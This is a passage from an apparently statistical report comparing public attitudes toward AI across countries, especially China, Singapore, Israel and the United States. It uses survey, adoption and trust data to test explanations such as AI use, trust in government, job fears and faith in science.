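The report's chart of excitement and nervousness supports the footnote. Stanford HAI describes the 2025 survey as covering 30 countries, but the chart shows 31, or 30 without China. Ipsos presumably collected the Chinese answers alongside the main survey and passed them on separately. Ipsos's 2025 report may therefore not include the Chinese figure or the size and makeup of the Chinese sample, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

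Panel bias probably makes the figure too high for China as a whole, but it could hardly close the gap with the United States by itself. Even if the panel missed half of all Chinese adults and not one of them was excited, the national figure would be 42%, which is still above the American 38%. (This assumes that panel members answer like other Chinese people who are online.)

Acquiescence bias can't close the gap alone either. Fewer than half of the Chinese respondents said that AI made them nervous, and anyone who agrees with every statement would have agreed with that one. At most about half could therefore have been agreeing automatically. In that extreme case, the excited share among everyone else would be

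(84 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 68%

which is still 30 points above the American figure, even without adjusting the American figure for the same bias.

Saving time may be part of what people in China like about AI. In the Ipsos data, about 78% expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with an average of 56% across all the countries. The share of people in China who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, while American concern jumped.

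Gallup's survey is the most useful check on Ipsos because Gallup also interviewed people who are offline. It found that the share of people who expected AI to help their country was 57 points higher in China than in the United States. Both pollsters found a very large gap using different samples and questions, so the Ipsos result is unlikely to be just a product of its panel.

Young people in China also report little fear of AI. In the GlobeScan survey, 13% called its dangers very serious, compared with 40% of young Americans. The gap is roughly three times its margin of error, even if each sample included only 200 young people.

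In the Ipsos data, Indonesians were about as excited about AI as people in China, but 39% of young Indonesians called its dangers very serious, almost the same share as in the United States and three times the share in China. Grouping the two countries together as examples of Asian enthusiasm is therefore misleading, because it hides how much more worried Indonesians are.

In January 2026, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each in China and the United States for the nine-country online survey by Jungherr and colleagues, carried out for bidt, a Bavarian research institute. The survey was mainly about military AI, but respondents also rated AI's general benefits and risks on separate seven-point scales. The benefits included economic growth and helping governments manage crises, and the risks included unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

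Some of these questions don't mean the same thing in China and the United States. Respondents rated whether AI would help political parties communicate with voters and whether it would help them manipulate voters. An American will probably think of election campaigns, but China has no competitive national elections, so it is unclear what a Chinese respondent would have in mind. This could explain part of any difference between the two countries' average scores on benefits or risks.

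Comparing average scores across countries can be misleading, even with good translations, unless people with the same underlying attitude give the same scores in every country. Statisticians call this condition *scalar invariance*. Jungherr and colleagues tested for it in their six questions on military AI. It failed when they combined all six into a single scale but held when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. Most polls on AI attitudes can't be tested this way because they rely on one question per topic, and the test requires several.

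### Whether people in China answer candidly

Survey respondents self-censor when they give a safer answer than the one they believe. This is a concern in China, where criticizing the government can have serious consequences. Respondents may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially online, where the panel company has their contact details.

Researchers can measure self-censorship with a list experiment, which lets people express a sensitive view without revealing it to anyone. They randomly divide the sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am worried about AI". People in both groups report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

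Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The difference between their averages therefore estimates the share who hold the sensitive view. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people are worried about AI. If only 25% say so when an interviewer asks directly, about 15% of people are hiding their worry.

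The method has two main weaknesses. People who agree with all five statements do reveal their view, so researchers have to choose harmless statements that hardly anyone would accept together. The results are also imprecise, because they include the random variation in answers to all the other statements. If each group has *n* people and the number of statements they agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

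1.96 × √(2/*n*)

With 500 people per group, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a direct question to all 1,000. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 4,800 people per group. An ordinary-sized poll of 1,000 people could therefore detect a large amount of hidden worry about AI among Chinese respondents, but not a small amount.

Political scientists have used list experiments in China mainly to study support for the leadership, and some have found much less support than direct questions suggest. Subtracting the same amount from the figures on AI would be a mistake, because people have less reason to fear the consequences of saying that a chatbot makes them nervous than of criticizing the Communist Party. The Ipsos statements are about products and services, many of them from private companies.

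AI isn't an entirely safe topic in China, however. The government promotes it as a national priority, so a question about whether AI will help the country is partly a question about government policy. People may therefore answer Gallup's question about the country less candidly than its question about daily life. If so, they might be more positive about the country than about their own lives, but 93% gave the positive answer to both. In Singapore, 83% expected AI to improve their daily lives and somewhat fewer expected it to help the country. The lack of a similar gap in China could be a sign of caution, but both Chinese figures are so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference.

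Other results suggest that Chinese respondents don't just give the answers they think the government would like. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, they supported weapons that kill without human control less than any other use it asked about, as did people in the other eight countries. Military technology is surely a more sensitive topic than chatbots, yet they still distinguished between its uses. That doesn't rule out self-censorship, since people could rank the uses honestly while exaggerating their support for all of them.

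In the GlobeScan survey, young people in Italy (13%), Japan (12%) and Thailand (12%) were about as unlikely as those in China to call the dangers of AI very serious. People in Italy and Japan can criticize AI and their governments without much risk. Fear is therefore not the only possible explanation for China's low figure, although that figure could still be too low.

For Chinese excitement in the Ipsos data to fall to the American level, more than half of the Chinese respondents who said they were excited (46 of 84 percentage points) would have to have been insincere. On Gallup's question about the country, about six in ten of the positive Chinese answers would have to be false. This much concealment seems unlikely on a topic that is only indirectly political. A smaller amount is quite possible, and combined with panel bias and acquiescence, it could make the Ipsos gap look much larger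 than it is. The direction of the difference between China and the United States is therefore much more certain than its size.

### Trust in AI in the four countries

In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, which also covered all four countries, employees reported whether they rely on AI output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable giving AI tools the information those tools need. This attitude is different from excitement, because people can be excited about a tool they wouldn't trust with an important decision.

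On average, 53% of employees trusted AI for work. Stanford HAI reports that over 80% of employees regularly used AI at work in five countries (China, India, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia), and that trust was similarly high there. In most of North America and Europe, trust was between 40% and 48%. Neither Singapore nor Israel was among the five, so on this measure China is grouped with emerging economies and Gulf states rather than with those two countries.

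The survey's online sample probably exaggerates the contrast between China and the West. Restricting the question to employees partly corrects this by excluding retired people in both countries. But Chinese office workers on a survey panel still don't represent farmers or construction workers well.

In Gallup's survey, majorities in China and Israel express high trust in AI's accuracy, but fewer than half of people in Singapore and the United States do, even though Singaporeans are much more likely than Americans to expect benefits from AI. China is in the high-trust group in both surveys, while Israel is there only in Gallup's. The two surveys measure different kinds of trust, and someone may believe that a chatbot usually gets its facts right without wanting to base decisions at work on it.

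## Whether wider use of AI explains greater enthusiasm

Singaporeans use AI about twice as much as Americans and are much more hopeful about it. People often warm to a technology once they find it useful, so heavier use probably explains part of the difference in opinion, but not most of it. On fairly generous assumptions, raising American use to the Singaporean level would make American opinion about 10 percentage points more positive, while the gap on Gallup's question about whether AI will help the country is at least 33 points.

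Other countries are harder to compare because the measures of AI use contradict each other. India is among the heaviest users in some surveys and among the lightest in data from an AI company.

### Microsoft's estimates

A country's AI adoption rate is the share of its people who use AI tools. Pollsters can estimate it by asking people whether they use AI, and technology companies can estimate it from activity on their own products.

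Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines the adoption rate as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this rate from anonymous activity data, which it adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population.

The newest figures cover April to June 2026. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai news report, gives them for the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the American figure. It also puts the Emirates at 70.1%, but that is the previous quarter's figure. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

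| Country | July to December 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Israel | 36.1% | 38.1% | – |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| China | 27.8% at most | 16.4% | – |
| India | 27.8% at most | 30.2% at most | – |

Italy was 25th and last in Microsoft's published ranking, so its rates are the upper limits for India and China, which were not listed. The United States was 21st in both quarters of 2026, behind most of Western Europe.

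Microsoft's data on AI use cover some devices much better than others. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), the company relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, such as Bing and Copilot. It only partly captures use on Apple devices, and it lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also describes the estimates for those countries as less certain.

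Microsoft's estimate for China is almost certainly too low. Begeek reports that 35% of people in China told Gallup they used AI every day, about twice the share that Microsoft estimates used it at all. Many people in China use Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao, often on their phones, and Microsoft could easily miss this use because it mainly observes Windows computers.

Microsoft's measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. It leaves out everyone over 64, whom opinion polls include, so it covers a somewhat different population from the one Pew and Gallup survey.

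### Claude use per head

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index of Claude use by country. It divides each country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In February 2026, Australia accounted for 1.6% of use and scored 4.1. Singapore ranked first that month, Israel second and the United States fifth, which is far above the United States' place in Microsoft's ranking.

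An earlier edition ranked the same two countries highest, but in the opposite order. *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's January report, gives scores of 4.90 for Israel, 4.19 for Singapore and 3.69 for the United States. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic gave India a score of 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

The index measures how much people use Claude, not how many people use it, so a country where a few programmers use it all day can score higher than one where many people ask it an occasional question. Claude's users are also a small minority. The Next Web reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 6% had used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the index can't measure AI use there.

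Claude use is higher in richer countries. Anthropic found that a 1% higher GDP per person was associated with a 0.7% higher score for Claude use, so a country twice as rich as another would be expected to score about 62% higher (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62). Microsoft estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the "Global North" (roughly the richer countries) used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the "Global South".

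### Surveys that put India and Nigeria first

When surveys ask people directly whether they use AI, the order of countries can reverse. In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. Google and Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) shows a similar pattern across 21 countries. Among the people asked, 91% in Nigeria, 83% in the United Arab Emirates and 80% in India had used an AI application for help with their work in the past twelve months, compared with 75% in Singapore, 58% in the United States and 46% in Japan.

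These results are less contradictory than they look, because online surveys of workers in poorer countries reach a small and unusually connected part of the population. If the kind of employees these surveys reach made up a fifth of a country's working-age people, and 80% of them used AI while nobody else did, the national rate would be 16%, which is about Microsoft's average for the Global South.

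Estimates of AI use also vary for Americans, even though nearly all of them are online. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports 57% from a Census Bureau survey, but that survey counted respondents if anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so parents who had never used AI could be counted because their teenager used a chatbot.

| Source | Date | What it counts | United States |
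|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI | 31% |
| Pew, in The Next Web | February 2026 | Adults who use AI chatbots | 49% |
| Census Bureau, in USAFacts | June 2025 | Adults in a household where someone used AI in the past two months | 57% |
| Google and Ipsos | 2025 | People asked who used AI for work in the past year | 58% |

Pew's 49% is probably more accurate for American adults than Microsoft's 31%, because Pew draws a random sample and its respondents can count chatbots they use on any device. If Microsoft underestimates American use by more than Singaporean use, the real gap in use between the two countries is smaller than in its table, and use could explain less of the difference in enthusiasm.

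Gallup's survey should eventually be the best source for comparing countries, because it doesn't depend on an online panel or on which company's chatbot people prefer. Antipov reports that 79% of Singaporeans had tried AI and 46% used it daily, compared with 3% and 1% in Malawi.

### Gallup's daily users

Antipov confirms that Gallup's median of 43% is the share of all adults who have used AI at least once, for work or personal tasks. Daily use is much rarer, averaging 29% in the seven "worried West" countries and 17% in the other 30.

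Gallup told Gault that it counts an employed person as a daily user if they use AI every day for work or personal reasons. Someone without a job counts if they use it every day.

Daily users were generally more trusting of AI and less worried about it than other people in the same country. Antipov gives these figures for the United States and Canada:

| Worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI |
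|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Only daily users are less worried than people who have never used AI. Occasional users are, if anything, more worried, though with about 1,000 interviews per country, the differences of 6 and 3 points could be due to chance. These results therefore don't suggest that occasional use reduces worry.

Use is much more closely linked to trust than to worry. Among Americans, 45% of daily users highly trusted AI to give accurate information, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who used it less often and 8% of those who had never used it. Daily users and people who had never used AI differed by 37 points on trust but only 6 on worry.

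Americans are more worried than Canadians at every level of use, by 14 points among daily users, 8 points among occasional users and 5 points among people who have never used AI. If both countries had the same mix of these groups, Americans would still be between 5 and 14 points more worried, whatever the mix. The actual gap is 10 points, so it could arise even if Americans and Canadians used AI equally often.

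Daily AI users in the United States also trust AI less than the AI-aware public in Israel, Vietnam, China or Nigeria, which includes people who rarely or never use AI.

### Keener users and less keen countries

It is tempting to go from "users are more positive than nonusers" to "countries with more users are more positive". This is the ecological fallacy in reverse, and the two patterns can point in opposite directions:

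| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI | 60% | 30% |
| Users who are positive | 45% | 80% |
| Nonusers who are positive | 15% | 60% |
| Everyone who is positive | 33% | 66% |

The last row comes from weighting each group by its size:

Country A: 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 15% = 33%

Country B: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%

In both countries, people who use AI are more enthusiastic about it than people who don't. Yet enthusiasm is twice as high in country B as in country A, although B has half as many users, because even B's nonusers are more positive than A's users. Most of the difference between the countries therefore has nothing to do with use. If B had as many users as A, its overall figure would rise only from 66% to 72%.

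Gallup found that daily AI users in the United States and Canada are less worried than other people in those countries. But the seven worried Western countries have more daily users, on average, than the rest of the world.

Fourteen countries are in both Pew's 2025 study and Microsoft's top 25 for AI adoption in late 2025. Among them, the correlation between the adoption rate and the share of people mainly excited about AI is about 0.1, and the correlation with the share mainly concerned is almost zero. France had the highest adoption rate of the 14, at 44%, but only 15% of the French were mainly excited. These are all high-income countries with adoption rates between 28% and 44%, so a relationship could still exist across a wider range.

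Gallup's seven worried countries provide some evidence that wider use goes with less worry. Six of them are in Microsoft's ranking for early 2026 (Malta is missing), and worry tends to be lower where more people use AI. The United States had the lowest adoption rate of the six, 31%, and the most worry, 74%. Ireland had the highest rate, 48%, and the least worry, 60%. The correlation is about −0.9, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six countries, all chosen because their people were worried. Even if the pattern is real, three in five Irish people who have heard of AI worry about it, although nearly half the country uses it.

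### How much more use could change American opinion

A simple calculation puts a rough limit on what use can explain. If users are more positive than nonusers by a fixed number of points, and new users take on the attitudes of existing ones, then

change in opinion = change in the share of users × difference between users and nonusers

If American use of AI rose from 28% to 61%, Singapore's level in late 2025, the share of users would grow by 33 percentage points. If users are 30 points more positive than nonusers, American opinion would then become about 10 points more positive (0.33 × 30). With the figures for the second quarter of 2026, the increase would be about 9 points.

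A 30-point difference is a generous assumption for most attitudes. Gallup found a difference close to that in Americans' trust in AI's accuracy, but the difference in worry between daily users and people who have never used AI is only about 6 points.

The next table applies the same calculation to the three supposedly enthusiastic countries, using Microsoft's figures for early 2026.

| Compared with the United States | Difference in use | Difference in opinion that use predicts | Difference in opinion that pollsters found |
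|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 32 points higher | 10 points | 33 or 41 points (Gallup: AI will help my country) |
| Israel | 7 points higher | 2 points | 20 points (Pew 2026: more excited than concerned) |
| China | 15 points lower | −4 points | 57 points (Gallup: AI will help my country) |

Differences in AI use can therefore explain at most about 30% of the gap in enthusiasm between Singapore and the United States, and about 10% of the gap between Israel and the United States. Wider use among Americans would close even the smaller of the two possible gaps with Singapore only if users were about 100 percentage points more positive than nonusers, which would require every new American user to switch from a negative view to a positive one.

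The Chinese row is unreliable because Microsoft's figure is probably much too low. But wider use doesn't explain China's greater enthusiasm even with Gallup's figure of 35% daily use. That is only 6 points above the average for the seven worried countries, and a gap of that size would predict a difference of about 2 points.

The calculation could overstate the effect of use, because users differ from nonusers in other ways. USAFacts reports that AI use was more common in American households earning $150,000 or more (77%) than in those earning under $25,000 (40%), and more common among people with jobs. If well-off people feel better about AI partly because they expect to benefit from it, some of the difference in attitudes between users and nonusers would come from that expectation rather than from use.

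The estimate could also be too low. People might become more relaxed about AI because their friends and colleagues use it, even if they don't use it themselves, and the formula leaves this out. Existing users might also use AI more often and grow more comfortable with it, which an adoption rate doesn't measure.

Gallup's percentages allow a more direct test of whether AI use explains differences in worry. If every American who has heard of AI used it daily and felt as today's daily users do, the worried share would fall from 74% to 68%. The United States would still rank first, ahead of the Netherlands, which is currently second at 67% and where most people don't use AI daily.

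### Use and opinion over time

Chatbot use can't explain the 27-point gap between Singaporeans and Americans in the Pew interviews analysed by Rice and Wu, because those interviews took place before ChatGPT came out.

Since then, American use has grown, but opinion has not become more favorable. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that in Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Under the same 30-point assumption, that 16-point increase should have made Americans about 5 points more positive. Instead, the share who were mainly excited on Pew's main question fell by 2 points between August 2024 and June 2026.

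Quinnipiac found the same combination. As Roser notes, it titled its March 2026 poll "Americans' AI use increases while views on it sour".

The fall in opinion doesn't show that using AI puts people off it. Americans also heard a great deal about layoffs and dangerous AI systems in those two years, and opinion might have fallen further if fewer people had found the tools useful. But something has at least offset any reassuring effect of use.

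Another possibility is that using AI doesn't change opinions much in either direction. Suppose a third of people use AI, and 40% of them are positive about it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, about 27% are positive. Then another sixth of the population start using it because their employers tell them to, and nobody changes their mind. Half the country now uses AI, but the overall figure is still 27%. Users are more positive than nonusers in both years (40% against 20%, then 33% against 20%), even though using AI persuaded no one.

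Gallup says its survey can't establish whether trust leads people to use AI, whether using AI builds trust, or both, according to Gault. Diego-Rosell called causality "the biggest unanswered question".

Some people in the industry think enthusiasm comes before wider use. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences*, an article about a survey of 40,000 consumers, argues that the countries leading in adoption are increasingly those where people see AI as an opportunity. Microsoft treats positive sentiment in Thailand and Turkey as one reason for growing use there. But enthusiasm isn't enough for high adoption, since RYT9 puts Thailand's rate at only 13.4%. In Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the leading countries are those that invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skills and use by government, investments that had little to do with how the public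 felt.

South Korea comes closer to a real test, because use there rose for a reason that probably had little to do with opinion. ChatGPT became much better at Korean with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and Microsoft reports that use surged afterward. It estimates that the South Korean adoption rate rose from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 37% by early 2026. If use makes people more positive, South Koreans should have warmed to AI, but an 11-point rise in use predicts a change in opinion of only about 3 points, which is too small for Pew to detect with its usual sample. South Korean opinion before the surge is more informative. Pew found that only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with half of Americans, even though South Korea's adoption rate at the time was no higher than the American rate later that year.

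A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether people become more positive about AI after they start using it or were more positive to begin with. Even then, using AI might not be what changed their opinions, since a new job or an enthusiastic friend could lead someone both to use AI and to think better of it.

A better test would be to give a random half of a sample free access to a good chatbot and some help using it, then ask everyone the same questions a few months later. If the offer raised use by 30 percentage points and using AI made people 30 points more likely to view it positively, the two halves would differ by 9 points. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error for that difference would be about 6 points, so a survey of ordinary size could detect it. Running the experiment in both the United States and Singapore would also show whether using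 the same chatbot improves Americans' opinions as much as Singaporeans'.

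## Trust in government, economic outlook and job fears as explanations

Differences in AI use explain little of the gap between Americans and people in Singapore, Israel and China. To explain the rest, pollsters and researchers have suggested that people in those countries may trust their government to keep AI under control, expect AI to help the economy, worry less about jobs, or have more faith in science and technology in general.

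Low trust in government fits the American case best. It could explain some of Americans' extra concern about AI, but probably little of their lack of excitement. Fear for jobs is the weakest explanation, because South Koreans expect job losses as much as anyone and are still among the least concerned about AI. These cross-country comparisons are all correlations, so they can't show that a change in trust or job prospects would change opinions of AI.

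### Trust in government

In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The average was 54%, and trust was highest in Southeast Asia, with 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. (A chart description on the same page puts Singapore at 91%. The gap with the United States is at least 50 points either way.)

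Pew asked a similar question in 2025, about whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the five national results that Poushter and colleagues highlight, alongside how people in those countries feel about AI.

| Country | Trust their own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 19% | 16% |
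| Indonesia | 74% | 32% | 14% |
| Israel | 72% | 21% | 29% |
| United States | 44% | 50% | 10% |
| Greece | 22% | 47% | 10% |

Pew's American figure is 13 points higher than Ipsos's, too large a difference to be chance. Indonesians gave almost the same answer to both pollsters, so the Ipsos question doesn't produce lower trust everywhere. The American difference is likely due in part to Ipsos asking about the government and Pew about the country. Americans who dislike the current administration may still have some faith in the courts, the states or the next administration. Trust differed widely by party in Pew's March 2025 results, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats saying they trusted the United States to regulate AI. The samples also differ, and some people may think a government can regulate AI effectively but not expect it to do so responsibly.

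Americans are either very distrustful of their country on AI or about evenly divided, depending on the pollster. Greeks are only half as likely as Americans to trust their country on AI.

Across the five countries in the table, trust has a correlation of about −0.9 with concern but only about 0.5 with excitement. Indians are the most trusting of the 25 publics, but the share of Indians who are mainly excited is no higher than the median. Five countries is a very small sample, and most of them are near the top or bottom for trust, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 25. Still, Poushter and colleagues report that individuals who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

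Differences between Republicans and Democrats give a rough idea of how much trust could matter. Republicans were 18 points more trusting than Democrats in 2025, and in June 2026 they were 7 points less likely to be mainly concerned about AI. If trust caused that whole difference, each extra point of trust would reduce concern by about 0.4 points. Israelis were 28 points more trusting than Americans, so trust would account for about 11 points of the 29-point gap in concern. It would explain almost none of Israel's lead in excitement, because only around one in ten people in each American party are mainly excited, despite the parties' difference in trust.

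That estimate is probably too high, since Republicans and Democrats differ in many other ways. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless will also think it easy to regulate.

People's trust in a government to regulate AI may have little to do with AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people with a favorable view of China, the United States or the European Union were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries in Pew's 2026 study, a median of 43% trusted China to do so, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. Pew researcher Moira Fagan linked the Chinese figure to improving views of China in many middle-income countries. Americans who distrust their own government to regulate AI may likewise be expressing their opinion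 of the government more than their opinion of AI.

Distrust can even make AI more attractive, because people who think officials are corrupt or biased may prefer a machine. Ipsos found that 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, compared with 45% who trusted other people not to.

The World Values Survey data show signs of both patterns. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 types according to their values and social position. The type most likely to call AI good for humanity (62%) was secular and individualistic, with relatively weak confidence in institutions. Among the type they call "institution-trusting civic joiners," 56% called AI good for humanity, slightly below the overall 57%. If trust in institutions were the main reason people like AI, this type should have ranked near the top. Yet within several types, including the most favorable one, people with more confidence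 in institutions had a better opinion of AI.

### Economic outlook

Ipsos concluded in 2025 that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". The countries where people were most excited, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where people most expected AI to benefit the economy.

The trouble is that "AI will help our economy" is already a favorable opinion of AI. Someone who likes AI will tend to agree with most positive statements about it, so the two answers would go together even if nobody had thought about the economy at all. Suppose a country's general attitude to AI has a correlation of 0.9 with excitement and 0.9 with the answer about the economy, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between the two answers would then be

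0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

and a statistician could report that economic expectations "explain" about 66% of the differences in excitement between countries (0.81²), although in this example they explain nothing.

A fair test requires a measure of economic prospects that doesn't come from people's opinions of AI, such as the estimates in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. According to Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026), the Bank estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries but only 4.5% in developing countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make noticeably more productive are similar, at 18.7% and 16.2%. About 1.3 jobs stand to benefit for every job at risk in rich countries, compared with 3.6 in developing ones, so people in Indonesia have better economic reasons to welcome AI than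 people in Canada do.

National wealth can't explain much of the difference in opinion, because wealthy countries were only slightly more concerned than the others in Pew's 2025 survey. It also can't explain why opinion in Singapore and Israel differs from opinion in the United States, since all three are high-income countries. Economic mood could still matter in ways these estimates miss. For example, rapid growth might make people more relaxed about change. Ipsos could check this by comparing excitement about AI with answers to an economic question that doesn't mention AI.

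### Jobs and inequality

In its 2026 study, Pew asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. TechSpot reports that a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% expected not much difference and 9% expected more jobs, while 25% were not sure.

People in richer countries were much more likely to expect job losses. All seven of the most pessimistic countries listed by АПН are high-income. Nigeria was at the other end, with 26% expecting fewer jobs and 27% expecting more. Uncertainty explains part of this difference, since in many middle-income countries people with lower incomes and less education were more often unsure. "Not sure" was especially common in Thailand and the Philippines. But uncertainty explains little of the American result. Excluding unsure respondents, about 83% of Americans expected fewer jobs, compared with roughly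 61% in a typical country.

People in rich countries were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on inequality. In most of the 37 countries, no more than 10% thought AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor. The highest share was 24%, in Pakistan.

| Country, 2026 | AI will mean fewer jobs | AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | 21% at most |
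| Australia | 76% | 52% | 53% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 52% |
| Greece | 68% | 42% | 50% at most |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 50% |

Without South Korea, this table would be decent evidence that economic fears cause concern about AI. But South Koreans are as pessimistic as Australians about jobs and inequality, and less than half as likely to be mainly concerned about AI, so a country can expect AI to destroy jobs without being hostile to it. South Koreans may think AI is worth the job losses, or that the losses are inevitable.

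Age differences also suggest that job fears are not the main source of concern about AI. In several countries, including Singapore, Canada, France, Sweden and India, adults under 35 were the most likely to expect job losses, but in most countries older people are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

Job fears and overall concern about AI have also moved separately in the United States, the only country where Pew Research Center had asked about jobs before. The share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI hardly changed. Job fears could still have made already concerned Americans more concerned, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

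Fagan suggested that people in wealthy countries expect more job losses partly because they have heard more about AI. That may explain the difference between rich and poor countries, but it doesn't explain why Americans are so pessimistic. In 2026, 48% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI, a smaller share than in France or Britain, where about 60% expected job losses. Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people more pessimistic. Stanford HAI reports that 39% of AI experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the American public, though experts are among the people most likely to profit from AI.

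Another survey found the reverse of Pew's income pattern. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that net concern about job losses was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. The Philippines had the highest figure (+61), followed by India (+40) and Indonesia (+36), while Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark were all below −40. The ISSP results look similar, with Filipinos the most worried and Finns the least.

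These surveys may not contradict Pew's, because expecting job losses is different from worrying about them. A Swede may expect AI to eliminate many jobs but count on unemployment benefits and retraining. A Filipino call centre worker may have no idea how many jobs there will be in 20 years but still fear losing the one that supports a family. The Express Tribune reported that people with insecure finances were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs, which supports this reading.

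Neither kind of job fear explains the enthusiasm that pollsters find in Asia. Indonesians are among the most worried about jobs in this survey and among the most excited about AI products in the Ipsos data. GZERO Media reports that respondents in the Public First poll often mentioned worries about jobs, misuse of AI and humans losing control of it.

### Faith in science and technology

Flanders and Nungsari looked for the characteristics that best predict whether someone thinks AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 40,960 people surveyed in 24 countries, 33,803 gave one of those two answers. They trained a computer model on hundreds of other survey answers, then tested it on people left out of the training data. The best single predictor was whether respondents thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. It was the only one that ranked among the ten best predictors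 at least some of the time in every country.

Faith in science is the most consistent predictor of a person's opinion of AI, but other answers contain much of the same information. Given one randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the full model rated the first as more favorable 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, it did so 75% of the time. Even with all the answers, its predictions are often wrong.

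This explanation is also partly circular. AI is a large part of what people now mean by "technology", so someone who has become afraid of AI may think less of science and technology as a whole. The circularity is weaker than with the Ipsos question about the economy, because the science question doesn't mention AI and also covers subjects like medicine.

Faith in science explains differences between countries much less well. Flanders and Nungsari grouped countries by values, and the table compares the three groups.

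| Group | Countries | AI is good for humanity, among those who said good or bad | Had heard of AI and said good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Ivory Coast, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 87.0% |
| Secular and liberal | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 94.2% |

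The last column leaves out people who said "don't know" or didn't answer, so it only compares people who had an opinion with people who said they hadn't heard of AI.

The religious and traditional group of four countries has the most favorable opinion of AI and the least faith in science. Within that group, people with more faith in science were no more favorable to AI, and possibly less. When Flanders and Nungsari trained their model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, its predictions for each of these four were barely better than guessing, and sometimes worse. People there seem to favor AI for different reasons than Canadians or Peruvians do.

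The group's lead depends on leaving out people who haven't heard of AI. Multiplying the last two columns counts them as not favorable, and the favorable share becomes roughly 54% for the religious and traditional group, 50% for the mixed group and 57% for the secular and liberal group, which moves into first place. This correction is imprecise because the samples from Morocco and Singapore contain no "not heard of AI" answers, perhaps because interviewers there didn't offer that option.

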